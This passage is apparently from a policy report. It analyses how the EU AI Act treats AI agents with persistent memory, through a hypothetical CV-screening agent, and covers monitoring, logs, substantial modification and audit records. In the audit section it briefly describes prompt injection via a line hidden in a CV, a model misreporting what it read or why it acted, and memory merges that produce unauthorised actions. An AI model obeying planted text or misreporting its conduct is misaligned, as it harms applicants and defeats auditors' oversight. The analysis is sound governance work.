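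The Act would have a gap if "input data" covered only the material for the task at hand, such as the CVs and the job description, as an employer could argue. Article 10 sets quality rules for the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system, and the Act defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters". The corrections never alter the model's weights, so they aren't training data. If they weren't input data either, neither Article 10 nor the rule on input data would set a quality requirement for the information that changed the agent's behaviour.

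On the broader reading, the employer has to ask whether a correction is relevant beyond the job that prompted it. A remark about an applicant for a senior post may be irrelevant to an apprenticeship, and a few remarks from two recruiters are a poor basis for ranking every applicant. The employer could limit each correction to its original vacancy until someone approves wider use.

### Monitoring and suspending use

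Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If those instructions cover only error messages and response times, the employer could track both and never run a paired-CV test.

The duty to act on a known risk is stronger. If the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A paired-CV test in which carers drop twenty places would probably be such a reason. An employer that never tests may never have one, so the rule burdens careful employers more than careless ones. Providers could change this by including a regular test of the live agent in their instructions.

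Article 4a of the amended Act allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect bias and they apply strict safeguards, but the article doesn't require them to look for bias. The employer doesn't need this permission for paired CVs, because these are artificial, but might need it to find out whether the career-gap instruction disadvantages applicants who have been ill.

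The duty to suspend use under Article 26 applies to the whole system, so turning off the agent's memory isn't enough, even if that might restore its original behaviour within minutes. The employer therefore needs a plan for screening CVs without the agent. The article doesn't specify when a deployer may resume use, but the employer should first delete the faulty instruction and repeat the test. Some failures also count as serious incidents, which the employer must report immediately.

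### Logs that expire before the memory does

A deployer must keep the automatic logs of a high-risk system that are under its control. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 19 places a similar duty on the provider for logs under the provider's control.

Six months is a short time to keep logs for an agent with persistent memory. The recruiter made the first correction about a career gap in the second month. An employer that kept logs for only the minimum period could delete the record of that correction in the eighth month, while the instruction was still lowering applicants' rankings. If an applicant complained in the tenth month, the employer might find the instruction but not who made the corrections that led to it.

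The retention period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so an authority could reasonably expect the employer to keep the record of a memory write for as long as the agent uses the entry or anything derived from it. But data protection law may limit how long the employer can keep remarks about named applicants. The employer could address this by removing the applicant's details and keeping the date, the vacancy and a code for the recruiter.

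### Telling workers and applicants

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. Most people the CV agent ranks are outside applicants, but the employer must inform internal applicants. Recruiters may also count as subject to the system if the agent stores how each of them makes decisions. The draft guidelines treat a tool that evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics as profiling. The employer would be wise to tell recruiters about the memory even if the Act doesn't require it, because they may write more carefully if they know that a hasty remark can become a standing instruction.

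The employer must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 26 doesn't require either notice to describe what the agent has learned, and it doesn't require a new notice when the agent's memory changes. EU countries may adopt rules that protect workers better.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's possible effects on fundamental rights before first using it. For most Annex III systems, the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A public hospital that used the CV agent would have to carry out the assessment, but a private retailer with the same agent would not. The retailer may still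 need to carry out a data protection impact assessment, and would have to use the information in the provider's instructions to do so.

The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also identify which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs. When it buys the system, the hospital could honestly leave carers off the list of groups at particular risk.

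The hospital must update any of this information that it later "considers" out of date. The career-gap instruction would call for an update because it creates a new risk for a particular group, even though nobody proposed the change. Article 27 therefore suits persistent memory better than ISO/IEC 42001's clause on impact assessments. But Article 27 sets no review dates, and a hospital that never examines the agent's memory may never consider its assessment out of date. The hospital must also notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results, but Article 27 doesn't expressly require it to notify the authority again after an update.

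In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment. This makes sense when two hospitals start with the same product, each with an empty memory store, but it would be risky if the second hospital received a copy of the first one's memory.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has published a draft template for the assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, in which the Commission could ask whether a system has persistent memory and who will review what the system stores.

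### Who holds the information?

The employer's recruiters fill the agent's memory, but the supplier has the results of the original tests and may also have the logs.

| Information | Who usually has it | What the Act gives the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests before sale | The supplier | Accuracy figures in the instructions, and results for particular groups "when appropriate" |
| Technical documentation | The supplier, which must keep it for ten years | No direct access, though authorities can request it |
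| Automatic logs | Whoever hosts the agent | Where relevant, an explanation of how to collect, store and interpret them |
| Stored corrections | Whoever hosts the memory | A system transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output |

Suppose the employer runs its first paired-CV test in June and finds that an eighteen-month career gap lowers an applicant's ranking by twenty places. If the instructions contain no figure for career gaps, the employer can't tell whether the agent learned this from recruiters or behaved that way from the start. The supplier could test a clean copy, but might know nothing about the recruiters' corrections. The employer can avoid this problem by running the test on the day of purchase and keeping the results as a baseline.

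Article 26 requires the deployer to send the provider relevant information from its monitoring, and the provider must warn deployers if it finds that the system doesn't comply with the Act. The Act also requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider and the company that supplies its model. It doesn't require one between the provider and the deployer, so the deployer has to negotiate access to logs and detailed test results itself.

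If a system continues to learn after sale, Article 15 requires the provider to design it to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The CV agent and its recruiters form this kind of feedback loop. Article 15 doesn't limit learning to changes in a model's weights, so a buyer can reasonably ask how the provider prevents such loops in memory.

### The timetable, and what applies already

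Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and general provisions including AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
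| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including CV screening |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start come under transitional rules, which depend partly on later changes to their design.

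An organisation whose agent isn't high-risk already has a few duties. One is to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use the agent. This duty was stricter before the 2026 amendments, when the organisation had to do its best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. For an agent with persistent memory, useful training would cover how long staff corrections last and how to remove them.

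The organisation must also obey the Act's bans, one of which prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety purposes. An agent that analysed voices in meetings and stored notes on who sounded angry could break this rule even if nobody had asked for the notes. Article 50 sets transparency duties for both providers and deployers. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Deployers must, among other things, disclose deepfakes.

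Articles 26 and 27 do not apply to these agents. A company can let an ordinary customer-service agent learn from ratings without any duty under the Act to monitor it, keep its logs or suspend it. Yet in Liu and colleagues' tests, misleading memories had the largest effect in customer service. The Act categorises systems by how seriously they could harm people, which is a sensible basis for legal duties but a poor guide to which agents will drift. A buyer who wants monitoring and logs for a customer-service agent will have to ask for them in the contract.

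## When does accumulated memory turn an agent into a new system in law?

Under the EU AI Act, accumulated memory can turn an agent into a new system if it changes the agent in a way the provider didn't foresee when it assessed the agent before sale, and if that change affects the agent's compliance or purpose. The size of the memory isn't decisive. If the provider described the learning well in that assessment, the agent can change a great deal without becoming a new system. Otherwise someone may have to repeat the conformity assessment, possibly the hypothetical employer. The duties for CV screening start only in December 2027, so courts have not yet applied this test to such an agent.

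### The test in the AI Act

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. An agent has undergone one if all of the following are true:

1. The system has changed since the provider sold it or put it into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
3. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

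The requirements in the third step cover areas including risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. "Affects" is a low threshold, because a change can affect compliance without making the system unlawful. A stored note that a recruiter prefers bullet points would not meet it, but an instruction that ranks carers twenty places lower probably would, because it creates a risk of discrimination that the provider's risk management has to address.

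*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4) of the Act, this duty applies even if the same customer keeps using the system.

Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The exemption covers changes to the system "and its performance", so the provider must describe both how the agent learns and how that learning may affect its results. Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. CERRE adds that the changes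 must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

### The Blue Guide's three conditions

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product-safety law. The European Commission explains that law in its Blue Guide, which isn't binding, though national authorities rely on it heavily. Under the 2022 edition, a software change produces a new product if three conditions are met. The table applies them to the career-gap instruction.

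| Condition | Does the career-gap instruction meet it? |
|---|---|
| The change modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this | Yes, unless the supplier anticipated rules of this kind |
| The nature of the hazard has changed, or the risk has increased | Yes, because carers now face a disadvantage that they did not face at purchase |
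| Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service | Doubtful, because the employer has been running the same copy all along |

Nannini and colleagues argue that the Commission wrote these conditions for separate events such as firmware updates and patches. Memory changes an agent gradually, without any new delivery. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

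The third condition is a smaller problem than they suggest. Read strictly, it would let almost any agent escape the test by learning at the customer's premises. But Article 43(4) applies whether the modified system is passed on or stays with its current deployer, and unlike the Blue Guide, the AI Act is binding.

Gradual changes are still hard to date. Nobody could pick out which of the 40,000 memory writes turned the CV agent into a different product. But the employer doesn't need to if it has a baseline from the day of purchase, because the paired-CV test works whether the change took a minute or six months.

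The Blue Guide also reduces the work a new assessment requires. According to CERRE, a company need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification did not affect. The supplier of the CV agent could concentrate on ranking and memory, and reuse its existing evidence on, say, the calendar link.

### Do frozen weights mean that nothing has changed?

A supplier might try to avoid the whole test by using an argument Osmond and Jego made in March 2026. They warn that, because the weights are frozen and memory is only stored text, a law that treats memory as learning could require recertification when "in reality the system has not changed at all".

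They were criticising guidance from New South Wales and New Zealand and a press release from the Bank of Singapore, and they didn't apply the argument to Article 3(23). The argument fails there at its first step, because the definition concerns a change to an AI system and the model is only one part of that system. Nannini and colleagues stress that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the law applies separate rules to the model and the agent.

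The CV agent plainly fits recital 12's description of a system that can change while in use. A supplier could object that the recital explains "adaptiveness" in terms of self-learning, and that copying text into a prompt isn't learning, but a carer's chance of an interview has fallen as far as if someone had retrained the model.

The argument could even backfire, because a supplier that insists its agent doesn't learn would have trouble claiming the Article 43(4) exemption for systems that continue to learn. The supplier could still rely on Article 3(23), which excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned.

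Osmond and Jego are more persuasive when they call for scrutiny of the developer's decisions about what to store, what to retrieve and how to prompt the model to use it. A supplier makes most of those decisions before sale, so it can describe and test them in the initial assessment.

### Anticipated adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

A week after Osmond and Jego, Nannini and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion. They divide changes after sale into three kinds:

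- **Anticipated adaptation** includes choosing among documented tools and retrieving documents to add to the prompt. It isn't a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- **Continued learning** alters the model's weights or decision rules with data from live use. If the provider didn't assess it in advance, it may be a substantial modification.
- **Emergent drift** includes unforeseen ways of using tools and persistent memory that gradually shifts what the agent does. Nannini and colleagues consider this the hardest case.

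The CV agent is hard to place in this scheme. It retrieves the career-gap instruction from its store much as it would retrieve a document, which suggests anticipated adaptation. But the instruction grew out of persistent memory, which suggests emergent drift. Classifying the change therefore requires knowing both the mechanism and whether the provider anticipated and tested the result, which brings the analysis back to Article 3(23).

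Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot lawfully put high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift on the EU market. They reason that a provider unable to detect when its agent has left the assessed range of behaviour cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging. They call this "the current legal position", but they wrote in April 2026, when they expected the high-risk rules to apply from August. The EU has since postponed those rules, so for CV screening their conclusion applies from December 2027.

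The delay doesn't change the reasoning, but the conclusion depends heavily on what "untraceable" means. Nannini and colleagues say that nobody has yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift in systems with several agents. If so, a strict reading of their conclusion would keep many of those systems out of the EU. A single agent with one job is easier to trace. The CV agent may drift a long way and remain traceable, as long as somebody repeats the paired-CV test and can tell which memory was in place each time.

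At a minimum, they recommend regular copies of the agent's memory, tools and policies, continuous monitoring against the assessed baseline, and automatic alerts when drift passes a set threshold. They also want the provider to have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. A supplier could write this at little cost before the first sale. Without it, the decision would fall to whoever noticed the drift, possibly under pressure to keep the agent running.

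### The CV agent under a narrow and a broad assessment

Suppose the supplier of the CV agent wrote a narrow description in its initial assessment, stating that the agent may store how recruiters want results presented and what requirements they state for a particular vacancy. A broad description might be that the agent may learn recruiters' preferences about applicants from their corrections. The career-gap instruction is the same in both cases.

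| Step | Narrow description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| Has the system changed? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the provider foresee the change? | No, because a general rule about career gaps is neither a matter of presentation nor tied to one vacancy | Arguably yes, because it is a preference about applicants |
| Does the change affect compliance or purpose? | Probably compliance, because it creates a new risk of discrimination | Probably compliance too, but this doesn't matter if the provider foresaw the change |
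| Outcome | Substantial modification and a new conformity assessment | No new assessment, if the description is good enough |

One sentence in the supplier's files can decide whether the agent counts as a new system in law. CERRE calls how broad to make the initial assessment a strategic choice for providers, because it determines in advance who will bear the burden of reassessment.

A supplier has good reasons to describe the agent's expected changes broadly. If it has fifty customers, each customer's copy of the agent learns from a different group of recruiters, and under a narrow description each copy could become a new system at a different time. No one outside the company has to approve the wording, either. Recital 43 of the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, indicates that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can need an outside assessment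 body, so the supplier of a recruitment system assesses its own product and decides what counts as a change it foresaw.

But the broad description in the table is too vague to justify the exemption. It includes no limit on performance and no measure for keeping the agent compliant, both of which the technical documentation is supposed to cover. If such a sentence were enough, a provider could avoid the test by claiming to have foreseen every change.

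A better description would let the agent learn a wide range of preferences but strictly limit their effect. The supplier could allow any preference related to the job, provided that an eighteen-month gap alone never lowers an applicant by more than two places in the paired-CV test. The agent could then store thousands of corrections without a new assessment. The instruction that moves carers down twenty places would fall outside the description, even though the supplier had foreseen that recruiters might express views about gaps.

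The supplier might also limit where a correction applies. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority wants organisations to keep an agent's memory separate for different purposes and users, with strict retention periods. Such a rule would make a remark about one vacancy less likely to become a standing instruction for all vacancies.

Before signing, the employer can check the list of pre-determined changes in the instructions for use. If the list contains only a phrase such as "the agent adapts to user feedback", the employer should ask for figures.

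### When the employer becomes the provider

According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, a deployer can take on a provider's duties under Article 25(1) by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, making a substantial modification to one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

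The employer would then have to carry out the conformity assessment, write technical documentation and run a quality management system for a product it bought from someone else. The original supplier would have to cooperate and share the necessary information, but CERRE points out that the Act leaves the extent of this help unclear. The Act also doesn't seem to require whoever modified the product to tell the original supplier.

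Article 25 applies to a party that "makes" a substantial modification, and it's not obvious who made this one. The recruiters wrote the corrections, the supplier's routine merged them, and nobody at either company decided that the agent should mark down carers. If the recruiters followed the instructions when they used the correction button, the better reading is that the employer only used the product. The supplier designed the agent to turn corrections into rules and was best placed to foresee what rules might result.

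The answer changes if the employer deliberately alters the system or its use. CERRE describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE thinks this is probably a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't anticipate it, which would make the retailer the provider.

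CERRE also gives four milder variants of the case:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the model on the past twelve months of applications, which may shift results between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.

CERRE leaves these questions open. Changing the scoring weights is most like the career-gap instruction, because it changes how applicants are treated without any new code or training data. The important difference is that someone in HR chose the new weights and can explain them, whereas the agent's memory can have the same effect without anyone choosing it. An employer that imports another company's memory store, or pastes in a list of ranking rules, is much more like the person who changed the weights.

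This uncertainty gives the supplier a second, opposing incentive. A supplier that expects its customers to count as the modifiers might prefer a narrow description, since the customer would be responsible for anything the agent learns beyond it. The employer should therefore specify in the contract who will carry out a new assessment if the agent's memory makes one necessary.

Article 25 works even less well for an agent that wasn't high-risk when the employer bought it. Its provider may never have carried out a conformity assessment, in which case there is no assessed baseline to compare it with. CERRE doubts that the rule on changing a system's purpose suits agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because the rule assumes that someone chose a new use. When a CV database learns to list some applicants at the top, nobody has yet chosen a new use. But once recruiters notice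 the ordering and rely on it for shortlists, the employer can hardly deny that it is using the tool to select applicants.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

US law has a procedure for changes manufacturers plan in advance, and it leaves less room for vague descriptions of them. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit statutory authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

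In guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific modifications it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, with criteria the modified device must meet. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and in combination. If a modification fails its criteria, the manufacturer can't use the plan to release it.

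The guidance allows for automatic changes and for changes that differ between sites, so the approach could in principle cover an agent with local memory. For the CV agent, such a plan would list the types of preference the agent may learn, require a paired-CV test before any new standing instruction takes effect, and reject any instruction that moves applicants down by more than two places. The combined assessment would be especially useful for the twenty memory writes about career gaps.

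The main difference from the EU system is that the FDA must approve a device manufacturer's plan before sale. In the EU, the supplier of a recruitment agent writes its own list of foreseen changes and may never have to defend it. The FDA also expects a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, so a description such as "learns from recruiters" would be unlikely to satisfy it.

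An approved change plan may also fail to account for effects on other systems. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses the estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a change plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it, because the scores it receives differ from those its maker tested it with. The same could happen if a second agent used the CV agent's rankings to decide whom to invite for interview.

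### CERRE's proposals and the missing guidelines

The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. *Article 96*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act (AI Act Service Desk), sets no deadline for them, although it sets one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product legislation. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported in January that the Commission would develop guidance on a range of practical issues during the year. Bollard, King and colleagues' *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) notes that the draft that followed in May covers only which systems are high-risk. The Commission does not appear to have published the guidelines on substantial modification by early December 2026.

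In June, CERRE suggested what they might contain. Its first proposal is a set of criteria for when a change affects compliance:

- New functions create new or greater risks.
- The system performs its task significantly better or worse.
- Qualities such as bias, robustness or interpretability change significantly.

The last of these criteria would cover the career-gap instruction even if recruiters thought the rankings had improved. CERRE would add numerical thresholds to the criteria where feasible.

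The second proposal is to sort changes by the layer in which they occur. CERRE distinguishes the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation's arrangements for oversight and responsibility. It doesn't list persistent memory, but its system layer includes the closest equivalents, new data sources and revised system prompts. The career-gap instruction has much the same effect as a line a developer adds to the prompt. The Commission could remove any doubt by naming memory explicitly.

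CERRE also wants lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. It recommends borrowing from EU guidance on medical-device software, which combines examples with a flowchart, and from the European Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance on that law, so the method is already in official use. For agents with memory, a list could include a new standing rule about whom to rank lower as an example of a substantial modification, and a stored date format as an example of a change that doesn't qualify.

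CERRE's most useful idea for agents with persistent memory is a periodic check on whether many small updates, each too minor to count alone, add up to a substantial modification. CERRE says only that the Commission "could consider" it, and warns about the extra burden on companies. It generally wants routine changes to stay outside the regime, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their products. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series of papers, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

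The burden would be small for a company that already tests its agent, as long as it compares each result with the results from the day of purchase. Suppose the career-gap penalty grows by one place a month. An employer that only compares each month with the one before will never see a change larger than one place, whereas comparing with the day of purchase will show a twenty-place penalty after twenty months and reveal a problem long before that.

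### Agents already in use before December 2027

An older agent may be exempt from these rules for years. The amended transitional rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk duties began to apply. The Act applies to operators of such a system only if it undergoes "significant changes" in its design after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, so the employer's duties to monitor the agent and keep its logs would not apply until then either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

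According to Recital 39 of the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, this grace period covers every unit of the same type and model, provided that the first unit was lawfully on the market in time. A supplier that sells one copy of its CV agent in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design in 2029 without a conformity assessment.

The growth of memory can arguably be a significant change in design. Recital 177 of the original Act, which Springlex prints beside Article 111, treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. If memory growth can cause a substantial modification, it should therefore also be able to cause a significant change.

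But the comparison is hard to apply to older agents, because a substantial modification is a change the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, and a system sold before the duties applied may never have had one. Article 111 also refers specifically to design, and a memory store that fills up as the supplier intended is a poor example of a design change. The recital on types and models rests on the assumption that units sold under one name are alike. If memory counted as design, the fifty customers' copies would soon have different designs and would lose the grace period on different dates.

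Ordinary memory growth is therefore unlikely to end the grace period. It is more likely to end if the supplier adds a clean-up routine that turns corrections into general rules, replaces the model, or gives the agent a new ability to write and run scoring scripts. This is a concern because a supplier could keep its code unchanged to stay in the grace period while the agent adapts through its memory.

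The hypothetical employer is a private company, so the 2030 deadline for public authorities doesn't help its applicants. If it buys its agent before December 2027, it should ask the supplier to agree in the contract to meet the high-risk requirements from that month, whether or not the design has changed.

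## What records would let an auditor reconstruct what an agent did?

An auditor needs to know what the agent was asked, what it remembered when it acted, and what it did. For each action, the record should identify the model version, the instructions, the tools, the memory items the agent retrieved, where those items came from, the result, and any human approval. Storing these records costs little. Preventing people from changing them later, rerunning the agent after its supplier has withdrawn the model, and complying with privacy law are harder.

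### Why prompts and actions are not enough

Suppose the employer logs every request to its CV-screening agent and every ranking. An applicant ranks tenth in January. In April, the same applicant sends the same CV for the same kind of job and ranks thirty-first. In Du's notation, the log contains the input x and the action a but leaves out R(Mₜ, xₜ), the notes the agent retrieved from memory. An auditor can see that the ranking changed but can't tell whether the memory, the model or chance caused the change.

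Some systems log the whole context window, which includes the text of any retrieved notes. The auditor could then read the instruction to rank applicants lower for unexplained career gaps, but still wouldn't know who wrote it, which corrections it came from or whether anyone approved it.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, show that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. An auditor who compares a log with a rule may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. Suppose the employer requires a person to approve every standing instruction about ranking. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't check that rule for any of the 40,000 memory writes.

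Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how much fuller records help in tracing a fault. They created 240 multi-step runs and planted a fault in half of them, such as a memory losing its source when software merged it with others. A program then worked backwards through the records to find the step where the fault began. It found the exact step in 10.8% of the faulty runs with standard traces, 16.7% with logs of tool calls alone and 98.3% with full records. When they removed the fields that link each item to its sources from the full records, the program found the exact step in only 48.3%.

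Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields, so faults in a real company would probably be harder to trace. But their results are still good evidence that ordinary logs miss a lot. They also cite a study that ran existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, and the program wrongly flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

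Chu's survey of agent security reports that every framework in one benchmark lost at least 30% of "causal audit evidence" in normal operation. Chu credits the finding to "Garcia et al.", but the numbered reference leads to *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), a different paper. It describes a scanner that looks for security flaws in an agent's code and configuration files without running the agent, and it contains no test of logs and no 30% figure. Buyers have no way to check the claim, so they shouldn't base a requirement on it.

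### One complete record

The record below is for the April ranking. It uses hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file or text. Changing even one character changes the hash.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 April 2026, 10:42 | The order of events |
| Model | The supplier's name for the exact version, in use since 5 January | Whether the model changed |
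| Instructions | Screening checklist, version 3, and its hash | Whether anyone edited the checklist |
| Tools | CV reader 2.1; applicant database, read-only | What the agent was able to do |
| Input | Vacancy 118; hashes of 64 CVs | Which applicants the agent compared |
| Memory retrieved | Item 14,530: "rank applicants with unexplained career gaps lower" | What the agent had in front of it |
| Provenance | The clean-up routine wrote item 14,530 on 12 March from four corrections by recruiters R-07 and R-12, all for vacancy 94 | Who taught the agent this, and for which job |
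| Whole memory | Hash of the store at 10:42; last snapshot at midnight | Whether a reconstructed memory is correct |
| Action | Applicant A-2291 ranked 31st | The result |
| Approval | None for item 14,530; R-12 to review the shortlist | Whether a person approved the instruction or the ranking |

The provenance entry shows that the agent applied remarks about one vacancy to another. An auditor could follow the item numbers back to the four original corrections if the log has a similar record for each memory write. The auditor needs these links because, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues, harm comes from a sequence of steps, including what the agent retrieved and whom it consulted.

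The harness should write these records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness should also record where each item came from, rather than copy a source named in the item's text. Otherwise an applicant could hide the line "approved by the head of HR" in a CV, and the agent might store it as fact. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one such line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

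A record should also state how much authority an item has. In another cited study, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label for the item's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. In the CV example, the label might be "two recruiters' opinion, vacancy 94 only".

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the agent's reasoning, including how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The employer should keep any explanation from the model but treat it as a claim. The harness can prove that the career-gap instruction was in the context window, but not that the instruction affected the ranking.

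The model version is the hardest field to verify. An employer can calculate a hash of an open model's weights but has no access to those of a closed one. Chu proposes that suppliers issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of the service, though the employer would have to trust the supplier. The certificate is part of Chu's "agent bill of materials", a list of everything that determines an agent's behaviour. The list requires a hash of the instructions, but a hash of the memory is optional and covers only its initial state. For an agent with persistent memory, standards should require both hashes, and the employer should update the memory hash as the memory changes.

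Recording these fields takes too little time and storage to justify leaving them out. In Shah and Kathrotia's software, recording a memory write typically took 15 millionths of a second and used about 500 bytes. At that size, records of all 40,000 writes would take up about 20 megabytes. The stored text, the CVs and the snapshots would need more space.

### Making changes to the log visible

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. However, an administrator with enough access may be able to get around that restriction. A hash chain makes such tampering visible, because software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

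hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function. The example uses invented four-character codes, whereas real hashes are much longer.

| Entry | Previous hash | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 10 February: R-07 moves an applicant from 4th to 19th, "two years out of work, no explanation" | a41f |
| 2 | a41f | 12 March: the clean-up routine writes item 14,530; approval: none | 7c09 |
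| 3 | 7c09 | 14 April: the agent retrieves item 14,530 and ranks A-2291 31st | e2b6 |

Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and someone changes "approval: none" in entry 2 to "approval: head of HR". The hash of entry 2 becomes 51d8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c09. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

Anyone who controls the entire log could recalculate entry 3 and every entry after it. The chain would look intact, but its last hash would no longer be e2b6. The employer can guard against this by sending the latest hash to its auditor every day. The auditor would then also notice if someone had cut entries off the end.

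Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed. A signature lets an outsider verify entries without relying on the system that produced them. They report that one system checked each tool call against the organisation's rules and wrote a signed, hash-chained record with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But an employer that holds the signing key can sign a rewritten history. Shah and Kathrotia's threat model excludes an operator who can rewrite the log. An employer facing a discrimination claim could be that operator, so in this case it is more important for an outsider to hold the latest hash than for the employer to sign the entries.

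None of these methods proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If the clean-up routine bypasses the harness's logging code when it writes to memory, the chain will be intact but won't include the career-gap instruction.

### Snapshots and replay

A snapshot is a dated, unalterable copy of everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including the model version, instructions, tools and memory. Replay means running the agent again from a snapshot, with the same or altered inputs.

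The employer can take one snapshot each midnight, instead of one for every ranking, if it also logs every memory write in full. Software can then rebuild the memory as it was at 10:42 by starting with the midnight copy and repeating the morning's writes up to that time. At about 220 writes a day, this is quick. The log must include merges and deletions, and the hash of the rebuilt memory should match the one in the ranking record.

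Even a perfect snapshot may not reproduce the ranking, because models generate text partly at random. Fixing the random settings reduces the variation, but a commercial supplier's servers may still give slightly different answers to the same request. The employer can therefore repeat the replay, perhaps twenty times. If the applicant ranks between 28th and 34th almost every time, the recorded 31st place is plausible, but if the applicant is usually in the top ten, the snapshot may be missing something. An auditor can establish what the agent did on 14 April only from the log.

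A second source of error is data left on the supplier's server. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests of seven families of open models in which the server kept temporary data from work the agent had abandoned. This data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. They expect this mainly in long sessions on servers that retain such data. Customers of commercial models often can't see this data, so the employer should at least record that it was hidden.

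Once a supplier withdraws a model, the employer can no longer replay the model's decisions unless it has its own copy of the weights. Running the April memory on a newer model shows what the newer model would do, which is useful for testing an update but is weak evidence about the original ranking. The employer should therefore run its paired-CV test on the latest snapshots before the old model is withdrawn, and keep the full results.

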